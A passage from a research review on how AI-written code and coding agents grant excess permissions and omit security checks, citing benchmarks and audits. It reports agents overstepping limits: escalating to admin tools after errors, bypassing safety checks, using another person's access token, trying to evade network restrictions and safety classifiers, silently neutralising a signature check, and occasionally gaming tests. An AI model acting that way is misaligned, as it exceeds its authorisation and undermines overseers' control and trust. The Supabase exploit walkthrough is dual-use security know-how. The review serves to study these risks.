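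Functions also get excess permissions when they share a policy. About 89% of the applications gave all their functions the same policy. In one task-list application, each of five functions needed one database permission, but the shared policy gave them all six, so the function that only listed tasks could also delete them. Filieri and colleagues asked the model for a separate policy for each program, so their experiment could not test whether models share policies when they design a whole application.

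These figures are less certain than a minimum found by running the program, because reading code can miss calls that pass through third-party libraries, and the permissions for those calls then look unnecessary. Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested the reduced policies on 31 functions from the four applications they could deploy, and one function failed because of the reduction. The human applications also differed from those in the AWS experiment. The model's average excess of 45% looks low next to the human figures, but the comparison is too rough to give a precise ratio.

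A comparison on the same applications would be more informative. Sherman's *Evaluating Automated IAM Policy Generation for Serverless Cloud Applications* compared models' policies with developers' and measured excess permissions in both. The published abstract mentions trade-offs between security and functionality but gives no figures and does not indicate whether models or developers granted more.

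A larger study from the same university tested policies that govern users rather than programs. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the code, comments and documentation of real applications but withheld the developers' access policies. The models wrote their own in Cedar, another policy language. On 1,450 test requests, Claude Sonnet 5's policies reached the same decision as the developers' 86.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's did so 83.9% of the time. *Reparo* does not report how many of the disagreements were cases where the model's policy allowed too much and how many were cases where it refused too much. Agreement with developers is also a flawed standard, since 55.7% of the developers' Cedar statements failed Cedar's validity check, although the 1,450 requests came only from applications whose policies passed it.

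### When are models too broad, and when too narrow?

A program's code usually shows which operations it performs, so a model can name most of the necessary actions and add only a few others. The code often does not show the name of a bucket or who should have access. A model that lacks such a detail can leave a blank or guess wrong, which makes the policy too narrow, or write something general enough to cover every possibility, which makes it too broad.

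In one application in the Mostofa study, the developers' policy allowed a single named user to view a photo album. The models did not have that name, and they wrote a policy that allowed any logged-in user to view the album. Mostofa and colleagues regard this as a sensible generalization to the intended audience. But if the developers meant to admit only that user, the models' policy gives access to everyone else with an account.

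Vague requests can cause both errors in the same policy. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) compared policies by their resources and conditions as well as their actions. They translated each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the access requests the policy allows. A solver then looked for access requests that only the model's policy allows and for ones that only a reference policy allows. If it finds only the first kind, the model's policy is strictly broader. If it finds both kinds, the model's policy is broader than the reference in some respects and narrower in others.

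Vatsa and colleagues gave GPT-4 loose descriptions of 47 policies, and in most cases the solver found both kinds of request. They read the model's policies, judged them too broad and blamed the imprecise descriptions. When they wrote the same requirements in a structured form that named the user, action and bucket, most of the policies were precise. GPT-4 is an old model, so its error rate is a poor guide to those of current models, but the difference between the two kinds of prompt is consistent with later results.

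Models also grant too few permissions when they can't see a requirement, as with the encryption permission. Mostofa and colleagues found further evidence of this by removing some of the material DeepSeek-V4-Pro could read. In a test on 12 applications, its policies matched 91.9% of the expected decisions when it had all the material. Without the documentation, they matched 47.7%, mainly because the model left out rules. Cedar refuses any request that no rule allows, so omitting a rule that grants access shuts out people who should have it.

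Excess permissions are more likely when the model uses a wildcard for a whole service, when the prompt encourages wildcards, or when the model drops a condition. People who test policies will notice missing permissions much more often than excess ones, because only missing permissions stop the program. In the AWS experiment, wildcards also fixed those failures easily, so anyone who judges a policy by whether the program runs has a reason to prefer them. The policy a team deploys may therefore be considerably broader than the one the model first wrote.

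## How often do AI-written applications ship with checks missing or switched off?

AI-written first drafts of web applications usually lack several protections that the prompt did not mention, such as a limit on login attempts. There is less evidence that models switch off existing protections, though researchers have repeatedly found debug mode left on. In the most careful audit of deployed applications, 64% had missing or faulty access checks. But the auditors did not examine human-written applications, and some exposure comes from hosting platforms or the applications' owners.

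A web application generally answers any request its code can handle, so a forgotten check makes it too open, unlike an IAM policy, which becomes too narrow when a permission is forgotten.

### Protections that nobody requested

Tenzai, a security company, gave five coding agents identical prompts for three web applications. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* lists the agents as Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin. Tenzai wrote in a talk abstract for AppSec Day Israel (2026) that the prompts specified the features and programming tools but included no security guidelines. It tested the 15 applications with code scanners and with agents that attacked the running programs, and people verified every finding. It found 70 vulnerabilities in total.

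The most consistent failures were protections that the agents never wrote, such as defenses against cross-site request forgery. For example, a malicious page can make a logged-in customer's browser send an order to a shop, and the browser may attach the customer's login cookie automatically. The usual defense is to include in each of the shop's forms a secret token that the malicious page cannot supply. A developer's blog post about the study, *Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit, Devin*, reports that none of the 15 applications had working protection against this attack, although two contained failed attempts. Only one application limited login attempts, and Tenzai bypassed that limit by faking the sender's address.

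The agents also left out security headers, which are instructions to the browser, such as a ban on other sites embedding the page. These omissions vary in importance. Without a login limit, an attacker can keep guessing passwords. A missing forgery token matters less in browsers that already withhold cookies from many cross-site requests, as Chrome does by default. Leaving out a header often removes only a second layer of defense.

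DryRun Security, another vendor, tested three agents and found a similar gap. According to TechIntelPro, every finished application lacked protection against repeated password guesses and had insecure defaults for refresh tokens, the credentials that keep a user logged in. Automated scanners can easily miss such problems. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* explains that pattern-matching scanners flag known dangerous calls but do not trace whether an application ever applies the login check it defines.

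Tenzai's authorization results are weaker evidence about defaults, because its prompts gave detailed guidance on who could do what. The agents handled simple rules well but complex ones badly. In one application written by Claude Code, a logged-in user could delete only their own products, but a visitor who had not logged in could delete anyone's. Similarly, in Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's experiment, a model left out restrictions stated in the request.

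The agents did much better when their tools supplied the protection. Tenzai found no exploitable SQL injection, in which a visitor's text runs as a database command, and no exploitable cross-site scripting, in which it runs as code in another visitor's browser. The agents consistently used database calls that keep commands and data separate. They often failed to clean up visitors' text, but their web frameworks prevented it from running as code. No built-in rule limits which addresses a server may contact, and all five agents wrote code that would fetch any address a visitor supplied.

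Tenzai tested only three applications, in December 2025, and sells a product that finds such flaws. The exact count of 70 flaws therefore matters less than the finding that certain protections were almost entirely missing from the code of all five agents.

### Settings that switch a protection off

IOActive's test covers far more tasks, with 27 models and tools each answering 730 prompts to produce 19,710 pieces of code. Automated detectors rated 52.6% of them fully secure and 31.6% fully vulnerable. Those totals include injection, faulty encryption and memory errors, so they are a poor measure of permissive settings. The table shows the results most relevant to access and configuration. Dividing the number of answers by 27 gives the number of prompts behind each figure.

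| Problem | Vulnerable answers | Answers | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on request rates | 98.8% | 81 | 3 |
| Insecure authentication | 96.3% | 108 | 4 |
| Performance data open to anyone | 92.6% | 27 | 1 |
| No certificate pinning in a mobile app | 82.2% | 135 | 5 |
| iOS transport security bypassed | 75.9% | 54 | 2 |
| No encryption between services using gRPC | 48.1% | 27 | 1 |

The bypass of iOS transport security is the clearest case of a model switching off a protection. iOS requires apps to use properly encrypted connections unless the developer writes an exception. But the result depends on just two prompts. If one of them involved an old server without encryption, for example, the app might have needed the exception to work.

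Certificate pinning is an optional addition to certificate verification. When an app connects to a server, it normally verifies a certificate that proves the server's identity. In Python, a programmer can disable that check with `verify=False`, which lets an impostor pose as the server. Pinning further restricts the app to certificates its developer chose in advance. An app without pinning still rejects an impostor whose certificate the phone doesn't trust. The 82.2% figure is therefore evidence that models leave out an optional protection, not that they disable verification.

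Browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading another site's responses. A server can relax this through CORS (cross-origin resource sharing), and a wildcard in its CORS settings lets scripts on any site read its responses. Browsers don't allow the wildcard to be combined with login cookies, which limits the danger. It is more serious when a server returns the requesting site's name in place of the wildcard and also allows cookies, because any site can then read a logged-in user's data. IOActive's list of the 25 worst categories has no entry for CORS, disabled certificate verification or debug mode, so it gives no rates for them.

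The evidence on debug mode is better. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had Claude Opus 4.8 build six web applications from prompts that described only what each application should do. Two used Flask, and both had debug mode on. Versions written from a prompt that also listed security requirements, including one to disable debugging, did not have the problem. The SOC 2 experiment also turned up a Flask debugger. SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* reports that 6 of the security company Xint's 23 critical findings in applications that AI had written or rebuilt were debug modes that let a stranger run code.

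Another 11 of Xint's critical findings were secrets that the model had written into the code or left at a default value. An attacker who learns such a secret can get past a login check that is otherwise correct. For example, many applications give each user a token after login and sign it with a secret key. If the key is a fixed phrase in the code, anyone who reads or guesses it can sign a token for any user. Both critical flaws that Andročec found were of this kind, and one let a stranger forge an administrator's session. Andročec also found an application that showed its administrator's logs to people who hadn't logged in.

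Even in a careful study, totals for "misconfiguration" can include problems the model didn't cause. Of Andročec's 75 confirmed findings, counting both versions of each application, 48 were misconfigurations. But Andročec supplied the same plain container file, which contains the instructions for packaging and running a program, for every pair. Some of the 48 findings, such as running with full administrator rights, came from that file and not from the model.

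Andročec generated each version only once, which is a problem because models' answers vary. When IOActive ran its prompts five times, scores on 13.8% of individual tests ranged from zero to perfect. In one run, for instance, the model included the settings that make it safe to read an XML file, and in another it left them out. A model's default is therefore better described as a probability than a fixed behavior.

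There are other reasons to treat IOActive's percentages with caution. Its report gives three different vulnerability rates for Python code: 33.7%, 43.4% and 60.5%. Small, old open models such as StarCoder2 and CodeLlama also outscored GPT-5.4. IOActive attributes this to factors such as training data quality. A simpler explanation is that the detectors scan code without running it, so a short or unfinished answer may contain less for them to flag.

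The tool around a model also affects its results. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% when IOActive queried it directly and 78.7% in OpenAI's Codex app, without any added security instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 55.9% to 63.4% in Claude Code. Tests of bare models may therefore overstate the problems in code that people get from coding agents.

### How a Supabase database becomes readable by anyone

In a traditional web application, the browser sends requests to a program on a server, and only that program can reach the database. Many AI-built applications use Supabase, a service that hosts databases and lets code in the visitor's browser query them directly. Nobody has to write the server program, but that program is where a programmer would normally check who is requesting what. The database has to do this check instead, through row-level security, a set of rules about which rows each user may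 read or change.

The upload service from the first section could use Supabase to store a table of files and their owners. These commands would restrict each user to their own entries:

```
alter table files enable row level security;
create policy "Owners can read" on files
  for select using (auth.uid() = owner_id);
```

The first line turns row-level security on. The rest is a policy that allows a user to read a row only if their identity matches the owner recorded in it. Without these commands, a stranger can get the whole table as follows:

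1. The stranger opens the website. The page's code contains the address of the Supabase project and an "anonymous key", which it needs to send queries. Everyone who visits receives both. This is intentional, because the key identifies the project and not the person.
2. The stranger copies the address and key using the browser's built-in developer tools.
3. They send their own query, asking for every row in the files table.
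4. The database checks whether holders of the anonymous key may use the table at all. If they may, it looks for restrictions on individual rows.
5. Row-level security is off, so there are none, and the database returns everyone's entries. If the key also permits writing, the stranger can change or delete them.

The owner is unlikely to notice that row-level security is off, because the website's own code requests only the current user's files and the page looks normal. Turning it on without writing a policy is an obvious mistake, because the database returns nothing and the page is empty. A hurried developer or agent might then add a policy that is true for everyone, which fixes the page but exposes the data again.

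PostgreSQL, the database software that Supabase uses, leaves row-level security off for a new table until someone enables it. This default makes it dangerous to leave row-level security out of the code, unlike leaving public access settings out of an S3 template.

The best-known case is CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. It concerns sites built with Lovable, a service that turns plain-English descriptions into working applications. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) reports that the databases behind these sites had insufficient row-level security policies, so attackers could access users' data without logging in. The entry has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

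The same failure also occurred at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents whose creator said he had written none of its code. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), the security company Wiz found in February 2026 that Moltbook's Supabase database had no row-level security policy. The database exposed 1.5 million API tokens, which work like passwords for programs, and about 4.75 million records.

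Agents can check for this problem. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build complete web applications, lists the Supabase tools available to them. One returns the anonymous key, and another returns security warnings, including any about missing row-level security policies. An agent with both tools could find missing policies before launch, but only if it requests the warnings.

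### How many deployed applications are exposed?

Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reported in May 2026 that the security company RedAccess had found 380,000 publicly accessible assets built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. This is the largest published number, and it came from a search for unauthorized use of AI tools by the employees of RedAccess's customers. About 5,000 of the assets contained sensitive corporate data. Axios confirmed several of the exposures, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank and full customer service conversations from a cabinet supplier.

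According to WIRED's account of the same research, *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, RedAccess found the applications by searching Google and Bing for the platforms' own domains, along with other terms, because the platforms host many applications there. In the passage that Slashdot quotes, WIRED reports that more than 5,000 applications had virtually no security and that around 40% of those exposed sensitive data. That would be about 2,000 applications, well under half of Axios' figure.

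Neither figure establishes a failure rate. Dividing 5,000 by 380,000 gives 1.3%, but many of the 380,000 assets may be ordinary public pages that need no protection. Search engines also tend to miss applications that require a login, so the sample leaves out many that worked properly. Some of the exposed data may not be real. According to PPC Land, WIRED could not confirm that the data was as sensitive as it looked, and the company behind Base44 said that two of the examples appeared to be test sites or to contain AI-generated data.

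Another security company, Escape.tech, scanned about 1,400 AI-built applications in October 2025. *Vibe Coding* reports that the scan found 2,038 high-impact vulnerabilities and more than 400 exposed secrets. That is roughly 1.5 high-impact vulnerabilities per application, but these figures do not show how many applications had any, or how many of the vulnerabilities involved access control.

Deng and colleagues sampled more carefully. They searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and Lovable, then kept projects in which AI had made the first commit (saved change) and had written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. This left 9,041 applications, including 984 web applications running at a public address. The researchers audited a random 200 of those 984.

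Two AI agents, each with two sets of auditing instructions, examined every application and produced 11,150 raw reports. After removing duplicates and implausible reports, two of the researchers reviewed each remaining candidate and kept it only if both judged it exploitable. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the applications had at least one. The categories closest to permissive configuration were very common:

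| Category | Applications affected | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 64.0% | 339 |
| Authentication failures | 51.5% | 176 |
| Security misconfiguration | 36.5% | 108 |

Of the 339 access-control flaws, 261 were in back-end code, which runs on the server, 77 were in code that runs in the browser, and only one was in a configuration file. These applications are open mainly because the code has no adequate check, which a scanner that reads only settings would miss. The categories don't separate missing row-level security from other missing checks, so they don't show how common the Supabase problem is.

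In one application, the login code looked up a user by email address and logged them in without checking the password. A comment in the code said the check would come later: "For now, just log them in." In another, the agent added a key check for a new group of functions but left 11 older ones unprotected. The researchers traced 50 vulnerabilities to unfinished work like the missing password check, 110 to protections that the agent applied in only some places, and another 100 to fixes that weakened security after something stopped working.

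Deng and colleagues also found injection flaws in 54% of the applications, whereas Tenzai found no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting in the 15 it tested. Deng's injection category covers more than those two flaws, and the deployed applications were probably more varied than Tenzai's three designs. Tenzai's good result may therefore not hold for AI-written applications in general.

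### How much of this is the model's doing?

Neither RedAccess nor Deng and colleagues ran the same audit on human-written applications. Deng and colleagues cite OWASP, an organization that tracks web security problems, which reports broken access control in 3.74% of applications. Their own figure is 64%, but they warn against comparing the two directly because the samples and methods differ.

The choice of method can greatly change the count. Andročec used code scanners, attacks on the running program and manual tests, and only 12 of the 75 confirmed findings came from more than one method. Attacks on the running programs alone would have produced 33. An audit with four AI-written reports per application will find flaws that a routine scan would miss, whoever wrote the code.

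A fair comparison would apply the same audit to human-written applications of similar size, age and purpose. Size matters here, as it did for cloud templates. In the Deng study, applications with at most 5,000 lines had 0.85 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, and those with more than 20,000 had 0.22. The human-written applications would also need to come from developers with similar resources. Half of the AI-written projects in the larger collection went from first commit to last in about eight days, and many of their owners may have had no security training. Startups with investors and professional engineers would be a poor control group, because any difference could come from their money, staff or security reviews.

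The platform can also be responsible. RedAccess told Axios that some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting. In those cases, the platform would publish an application to everyone even if the model had written it well. The platforms replied that owners often chose to make their applications public. Replit's chief executive said that public applications are supposed to be accessible, and Base44 said that the owners of two of the applications had deliberately made them public. Both companies have an interest in blaming users, and RedAccess has an interest in finding exposures. Whichever side is right, the fact that an application is public is weak evidence about the model that wrote it.

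Deng and colleagues avoid part of this problem. They checked that an AI-written commit had introduced each vulnerability, and they looked for the reason in the code, comments and project files. They classified 658 vulnerabilities, or 55.5%, as violations of security rules that the user had not spelled out, such as checking permissions on the server. Only nine vulnerabilities came from an explicit insecure instruction. This suggests users rarely ask for weak security, although the true number of such instructions is probably higher because most conversations between users and agents are not saved with the code.

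The researchers then tested whether a newer mid-range model, GPT-5.6-Terra, would make the same mistakes. They chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each application to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked the model for the same feature again with a short prompt that did not mention the missing protection. The same or a similar flaw returned in 54 of 210 runs (25.7%). The rate was 24.2% among flaws that came from unstated security rules.

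An earlier agent had already failed on these tasks, so the model would probably make each mistake less often on a random set of tasks. But the researchers counted only the original flaw in each case, and an application needs many separate protections. Small failure rates compound, as they do when a template must pass every scanner rule. If a model had an independent 5% chance of omitting each of 20 checks, it would leave out at least one in 64% of its applications.

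## Do coding agents reach for wider access when something fails?

In simulations, many models reach for wider access when something fails. In one benchmark, six of eleven models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios, although the lowest rates were under 10%. There is less evidence from agents working on real files, but it is more reassuring, at least about switching off checks. Nobody seems to have measured how much agents broaden a real access policy after the cloud provider refuses a request.

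A model that writes a single file never finds out whether the file works. A coding agent runs commands, reads the results and usually keeps going until the errors stop. Suppose an agent deploys the upload service with a tight policy, and the bucket uses a customer-managed encryption key:

1. The program tries to store a file. AWS refuses, because the policy does not allow `kms:GenerateDataKey`.
2. The agent reads the error. It could add that one action for that one key.
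3. It could instead change the policy to allow `"Action": "*"` on `"Resource": "*"`.
4. The upload works either way, and the agent reports success.

Granting only the denied permission may lead to another refusal if a second permission is missing, whereas a wildcard prevents all such refusals at once. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that an agent's tools rarely show how much authority each option requires.

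### What models do after a tool fails

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this tendency with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each gives the model a task and six tools, three with narrow access and three with broad. Any of the six can complete the task alone. Two models checked this for every tool, and human reviewers discarded scenarios in which a narrow tool could not complete the task alone.

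The first call to each narrow tool returns a temporary error, such as a briefly unavailable service, but a second call succeeds. The broad tools work on the first call. The model has up to five turns, and its instructions allow it to retry or try other tools after a failure. They do not mention least privilege.

In one scenario, a user asked Qwen3-4B to enroll a student in a biology course. The model called the tool for enrollment through an adviser and got an error with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying, it called `admin_force_entry_tool`, which enrolled the student by bypassing the usual constraints.

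The main measure is the over-privileged tool use rate, the share of scenarios in which a model uses a broad tool while a sufficient narrow one is still available. Yang and colleagues also count how many different narrow tools the model tried first. Zero means that it went straight to broad access, and a higher number means that it escalated after a failure. The overall rates in this table combine the published results for five types of risk:

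| Model | All scenarios | Coding | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 65.7% | 64.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 52.2% | 51.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | 59.7% | 53.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | 41.8% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 26.9% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 25.4% | 46.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% | 23.1% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | 16.4% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 13.4% | 14.3% |
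| GLM-5 | 8.6% | 10.4% | 16.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 6.0% | 7.1% |

Nine of the eleven models did worse on infrastructure scenarios than overall. Yang and colleagues suggest that troubleshooting makes powerful operations look like a legitimate response to failure. The benchmark has only about 56 of these scenarios, though, so each one changes a model's rate by almost two percentage points.

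GPT-5.2 rarely chose a broad tool first. Of its 53 unnecessary uses of broad access, 5 were first choices, 13 came after it tried one narrow tool, and 35 came after it tried two. In all 48 cases that followed a failure, a retry would have worked.

Yang and colleagues think that repeated failures reduce a model's confidence in the narrow tools. But part of the rise in broad access could come from which tools are left. After two narrow tools fail, one narrow tool and three broad ones remain untried, so a model that picks an untried tool at random would choose a broad one three times out of four. Adding more narrow tools to each scenario would help separate the two explanations.

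Among the types of broad access, most models were especially likely to use administrator-level tools or tools that skip a validation or approval step. The three most careful models mostly avoided skipping such steps (0.9% of the relevant scenarios for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, 3.4% for GLM-5 and 5.2% for GPT-5.2). They were more likely to make a permanent change when a temporary one would do (6.6%, 11.0% and 16.5%, respectively), perhaps because a tool that bypasses approval is easier to recognize as risky. Unnecessary permanent changes matter for configuration because a broad policy stays in place long after the error that prompted it.

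### Choosing broad access when nothing has failed

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, most of them newer than those in ToolPrivBench, without simulating any failures. The benchmark covers email, online shopping and file management. It is built around skills, which are documents containing an agent's instructions and limits for a type of task.

In the first test, the model reads short descriptions of 20 skills and picks one for each of 600 requests. In the second, which has 1,543 requests, the model receives one skill's full document and a list of every tool in that skill's domain, and names the tools it would use. The skills and tools have five levels of access, from viewing information to bulk administration, but the model doesn't see the levels.

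The models chose too broad a skill for 30.5% to 52.7% of requests. The range for file management, the domain closest to coding, was similar. In the second test, the models went beyond the smallest sufficient set of tools for 43.8% to 61.2% of requests. The paper's headline failure rates are somewhat higher for some models because they count empty or unreadable answers as failures.

The second test probably overstates the problem. It counts any tool outside the smallest set as excess privilege, even one that only views something harmless. In the shopping domain, none of the ten capable models tested named exactly the expected tools for more than 2.2% of requests, so the answer key may be stricter than the task requires.

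Models failed much more often when a broader tool needed fewer details. In the second test, failure rates on these requests were between 75.0% and 97.8%, compared with 4.5% to 50.9% on the plainest requests. To count the messages in an email folder, for example, the narrow tool needs the names of the folder and account, while the broad `inbox_summary` needs nothing. IAM policies present a similar choice, because a model that doesn't know a bucket's name can write a wildcard instead.

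FORTIS and ToolPrivBench both found that models often take more access than a task needs, and that they do so more when the narrow option requires extra work. That work is another attempt in ToolPrivBench and more details to fill in for FORTIS. They report different rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a broad tool in 2.6% of ToolPrivBench's scenarios but picked too broad a skill for 40.3% of FORTIS's requests. Each number depends on how tempting the test makes the broad option, so neither is a general rate for the model.

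### Agents that run real commands

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents, running six different models, on 500 ordinary tasks. The agents ran real commands in isolated containers instead of using simulated tools. A program then checked each of the roughly 7,500 runs for actions outside the scope of the task, such as deleting a backup of passwords while tidying a folder. Agents took such actions in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model.

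This table shows the categories closest to widening access or removing a check. The figures come from a repeat run of the benchmark.

| Out-of-scope action | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing a safety check | 36.7% | 25.6% | 35.3% | 3.3% |
| Overreaching in configuration | 45.0% | 20.0% | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Removing an obstacle | 8.0% | 6.7% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
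| Gaming tests | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Taking administrator rights | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Bypassing a safety check includes removing code that requires users to log in. The rates are high, but the researchers kept only scenarios containing a trap that a reckless agent would fall into and a cautious one would avoid. Each category also has only 13 to 30 scenarios, and the results don't show whether an error preceded the behavior. *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark, reports such behavior in 19.51% of tasks. Because it searches for scenarios likely to trigger the behavior, its figure is even less suitable as an estimate of everyday frequency.

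The software around the model mattered more than the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. Qu and colleagues had turned off the agents' permission checks, which would ordinarily give Claude Code users chances to refuse. Users might not have refused, though. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

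*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real developer sessions and classified 10.20% of the episodes in which agent and developer were misaligned as overreach initiated by the agent. Typically, the agent edited code when asked for an explanation or added infrastructure nobody had requested. The figure gives only a rough idea of how often agents exceed a request, because it is a share of problem episodes rather than of sessions, and it does not separate wider access from other kinds of overreach.

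### Do agents switch off checks to finish a task?

Coding agents sometimes weaken security while fixing something else. This accounts for about 8% of the vulnerabilities that Deng and colleagues confirmed in deployed applications. But controlled tests of agents have found little deliberate removal of checks.

Han (2026), in *Nothing Breaks*, had GPT-5.1 edit a script that verifies a software release's digital signature before installing it. In one set of 20 runs, the automated release process really did fail intermittently, and Han asked the model to get it passing. The model kept the signature check in all 20 runs, but with so few runs, the true rate of removal could still be as high as 16%.

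But when Han planted a paragraph in the project's documentation that described the check itself as flaky, the agent made the check useless in all 20 runs. It left the verification command in the script but ignored the result, so a reviewer searching for the command would still find it. This is closer to following bad advice than to acting on a default, but real projects may contain such advice too.

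Han also asked GPT-5.1 to make an SSH server's configuration compatible with older clients that were failing to connect. In 9 of 20 runs, the agent added outdated encryption algorithms that the server software no longer supported, so the server would not start. Here the agent did respond to a reported failure by trying to allow weaker encryption, although that is a natural way to meet a request for broad compatibility. The mistake was obvious because the server failed to start. If the software had still supported those algorithms, the server would have started normally with weaker encryption.

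The available field evidence suggests that coding agents show restraint. Han searched a public collection of code changes by five coding agents, including 9,659 changes to release and automation files. Only 23 of these mentioned a signature check, and none removed it or made it optional. Han also found two changes that added `--trusted-host` to a command that installs Python packages. This option accepts a download server without a valid certificate, but it is unclear from the changes whether a certificate error prompted its use. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that, depending on the agent, 93% to 100% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) it examined left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged, though many of them may have had nothing to do with security.

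Tests are another check that an agent could disable. *TDFlow* (2025) lists ways to suppress a failing test, such as skipping it, weakening what it verifies or setting a variable that turns checks off. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 steps by four coding agents for tampering. The agents edited test files in 445 of those steps, as expected, since the tasks asked for new tests. They never marked a test to be skipped, and their code never passed while the original tests failed.

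Agents could also weaken tests less visibly by replacing real components with stand-ins called mocks. A mocked database might accept a request the real one would refuse. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' commits to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. Mocks are a normal part of testing, so the difference doesn't establish that agents use them to get past errors. There seem to be no published rates of agents disabling linters, the programs that flag suspicious code.

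Developers' system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, contain some examples from actual use. In *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, a video about one such card, Claudius Papirus describes Anthropic asking the model to submit a code change on GitHub. The model was not logged in, so it searched the system, found another person's access token and used that instead of asking for credentials. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the same card, also mentions the model acquiring tokens and taking risky actions without permission. Neither source gives a frequency.

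Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught occasional attempts by the later Claude Opus 5 to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers and, more rarely, to use a service without authorization. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and such attempts appeared in less than 0.01% of the monitored completions. The rate per session could be much higher, because an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one session. If the rate were 0.01% and the attempts were spread evenly, about 2% of sessions with 200 completions would include one.

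Ignorance may explain such behavior only in part. Anthropic says in its card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that analysis of its internal activity indicates it is aware that these actions are transgressive.

### From simulated tools to real configurations

ToolPrivBench deliberately excluded errors such as "permission denied", so wider access was never the right response to a failure. In cloud configuration, refused requests are common and often require another permission. It then matters whether the agent adds one action or a wildcard, which ToolPrivBench doesn't measure. Real refusals could make agents more or less careful than the simulated errors did. They draw attention to permissions, which might encourage a broad grant, but AWS's error message often names the refused action, which makes it easy to grant only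 that one.

Choosing a tool from a menu is also different from writing a policy. A name like `admin_force_entry_tool` makes the tool's power obvious, whereas wildcards also appear in good policies. A model could reliably avoid such tools and still overuse wildcards. The low rates for the most careful models are therefore weak evidence that they write tight policies under pressure.

A broad policy also has longer-lasting consequences than a broad tool call, because it applies every time the program runs rather than ending with the task. Excess permissions don't cause errors, so an agent that responds to errors will widen a policy when access is missing but has no reason to narrow it again. Even an agent that escalates only occasionally could leave a long project with several excessive grants.

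Researchers already have most of what they would need to test this directly. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) describes a system that returns AWS's deployment errors to a model so it can correct its template. Filieri and colleagues have the smallest working policies for their test programs. An experiment could remove one necessary permission from each policy and let an agent respond to errors until the program ran again. Comparing the repaired policy's actions and resources with the original's would show how much access the agent added for each refusal.

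## How much depends on what the user leaves unsaid?

Models can write many of the protections they leave out, and often do once the user mentions security. In the most direct test, adding one sentence to the prompt raised the share of expected controls that models included from 47–88% to 86–100%. But a general request for security doesn't specify who needs access, and it has usually helped much less in existing projects.

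According to the missing-context hypothesis, models write permissive settings because requests leave out the facts that would call for tighter ones. For example, the request "Write Terraform for a service that stores uploaded files" does not specify whether the service is a classroom demonstration or will hold medical records, which addresses the administrators connect from, or whether visitors may see one another's files. Access logs and a retention schedule would be unnecessary for an afternoon's demonstration, but a hospital would need them. The model has to choose settings without knowing which case applies.

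*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), a comparison of models, describes a model that wrote insecure code and added the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" The model may have interpreted the task as a demonstration, but the comment also shows that it identified the problem and wrote the code anyway.

A model can fail in two ways. It may lack a fact that only the user has, such as the office's IP address range. Or it may omit a protection that it has learned about and could apply without more facts, as when it leaves Flask's debugger on. Many cases fall in between. Whether a download page needs a login depends on its audience, but if the page serves other people's personal documents, the model can make a good guess that it does.

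### One sentence about SOC 2

Vanta's experiment, *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?*, used three Claude models and four tasks. One version of each prompt was functional-only. The other added a single sentence stating that the data was sensitive and that the program was subject to SOC 2. The sentence did not name any control. Each model answered each prompt once, in a new session and an empty folder, which produced 24 programs. The table shows the share of expected controls without and with the sentence:

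| Task | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login service | 86% → 86% | 79% → 86% | 86% → 89% |
| Database template (Terraform) | 77% → 100% | 77% → 100% | 88% → 100% |
| Upload handler for personal data | 50% → 92% | 50% → 100% | 75% → 100% |
| Command-line tool for S3 | 47% → 87% | 47% → 93% | 50% → 100% |

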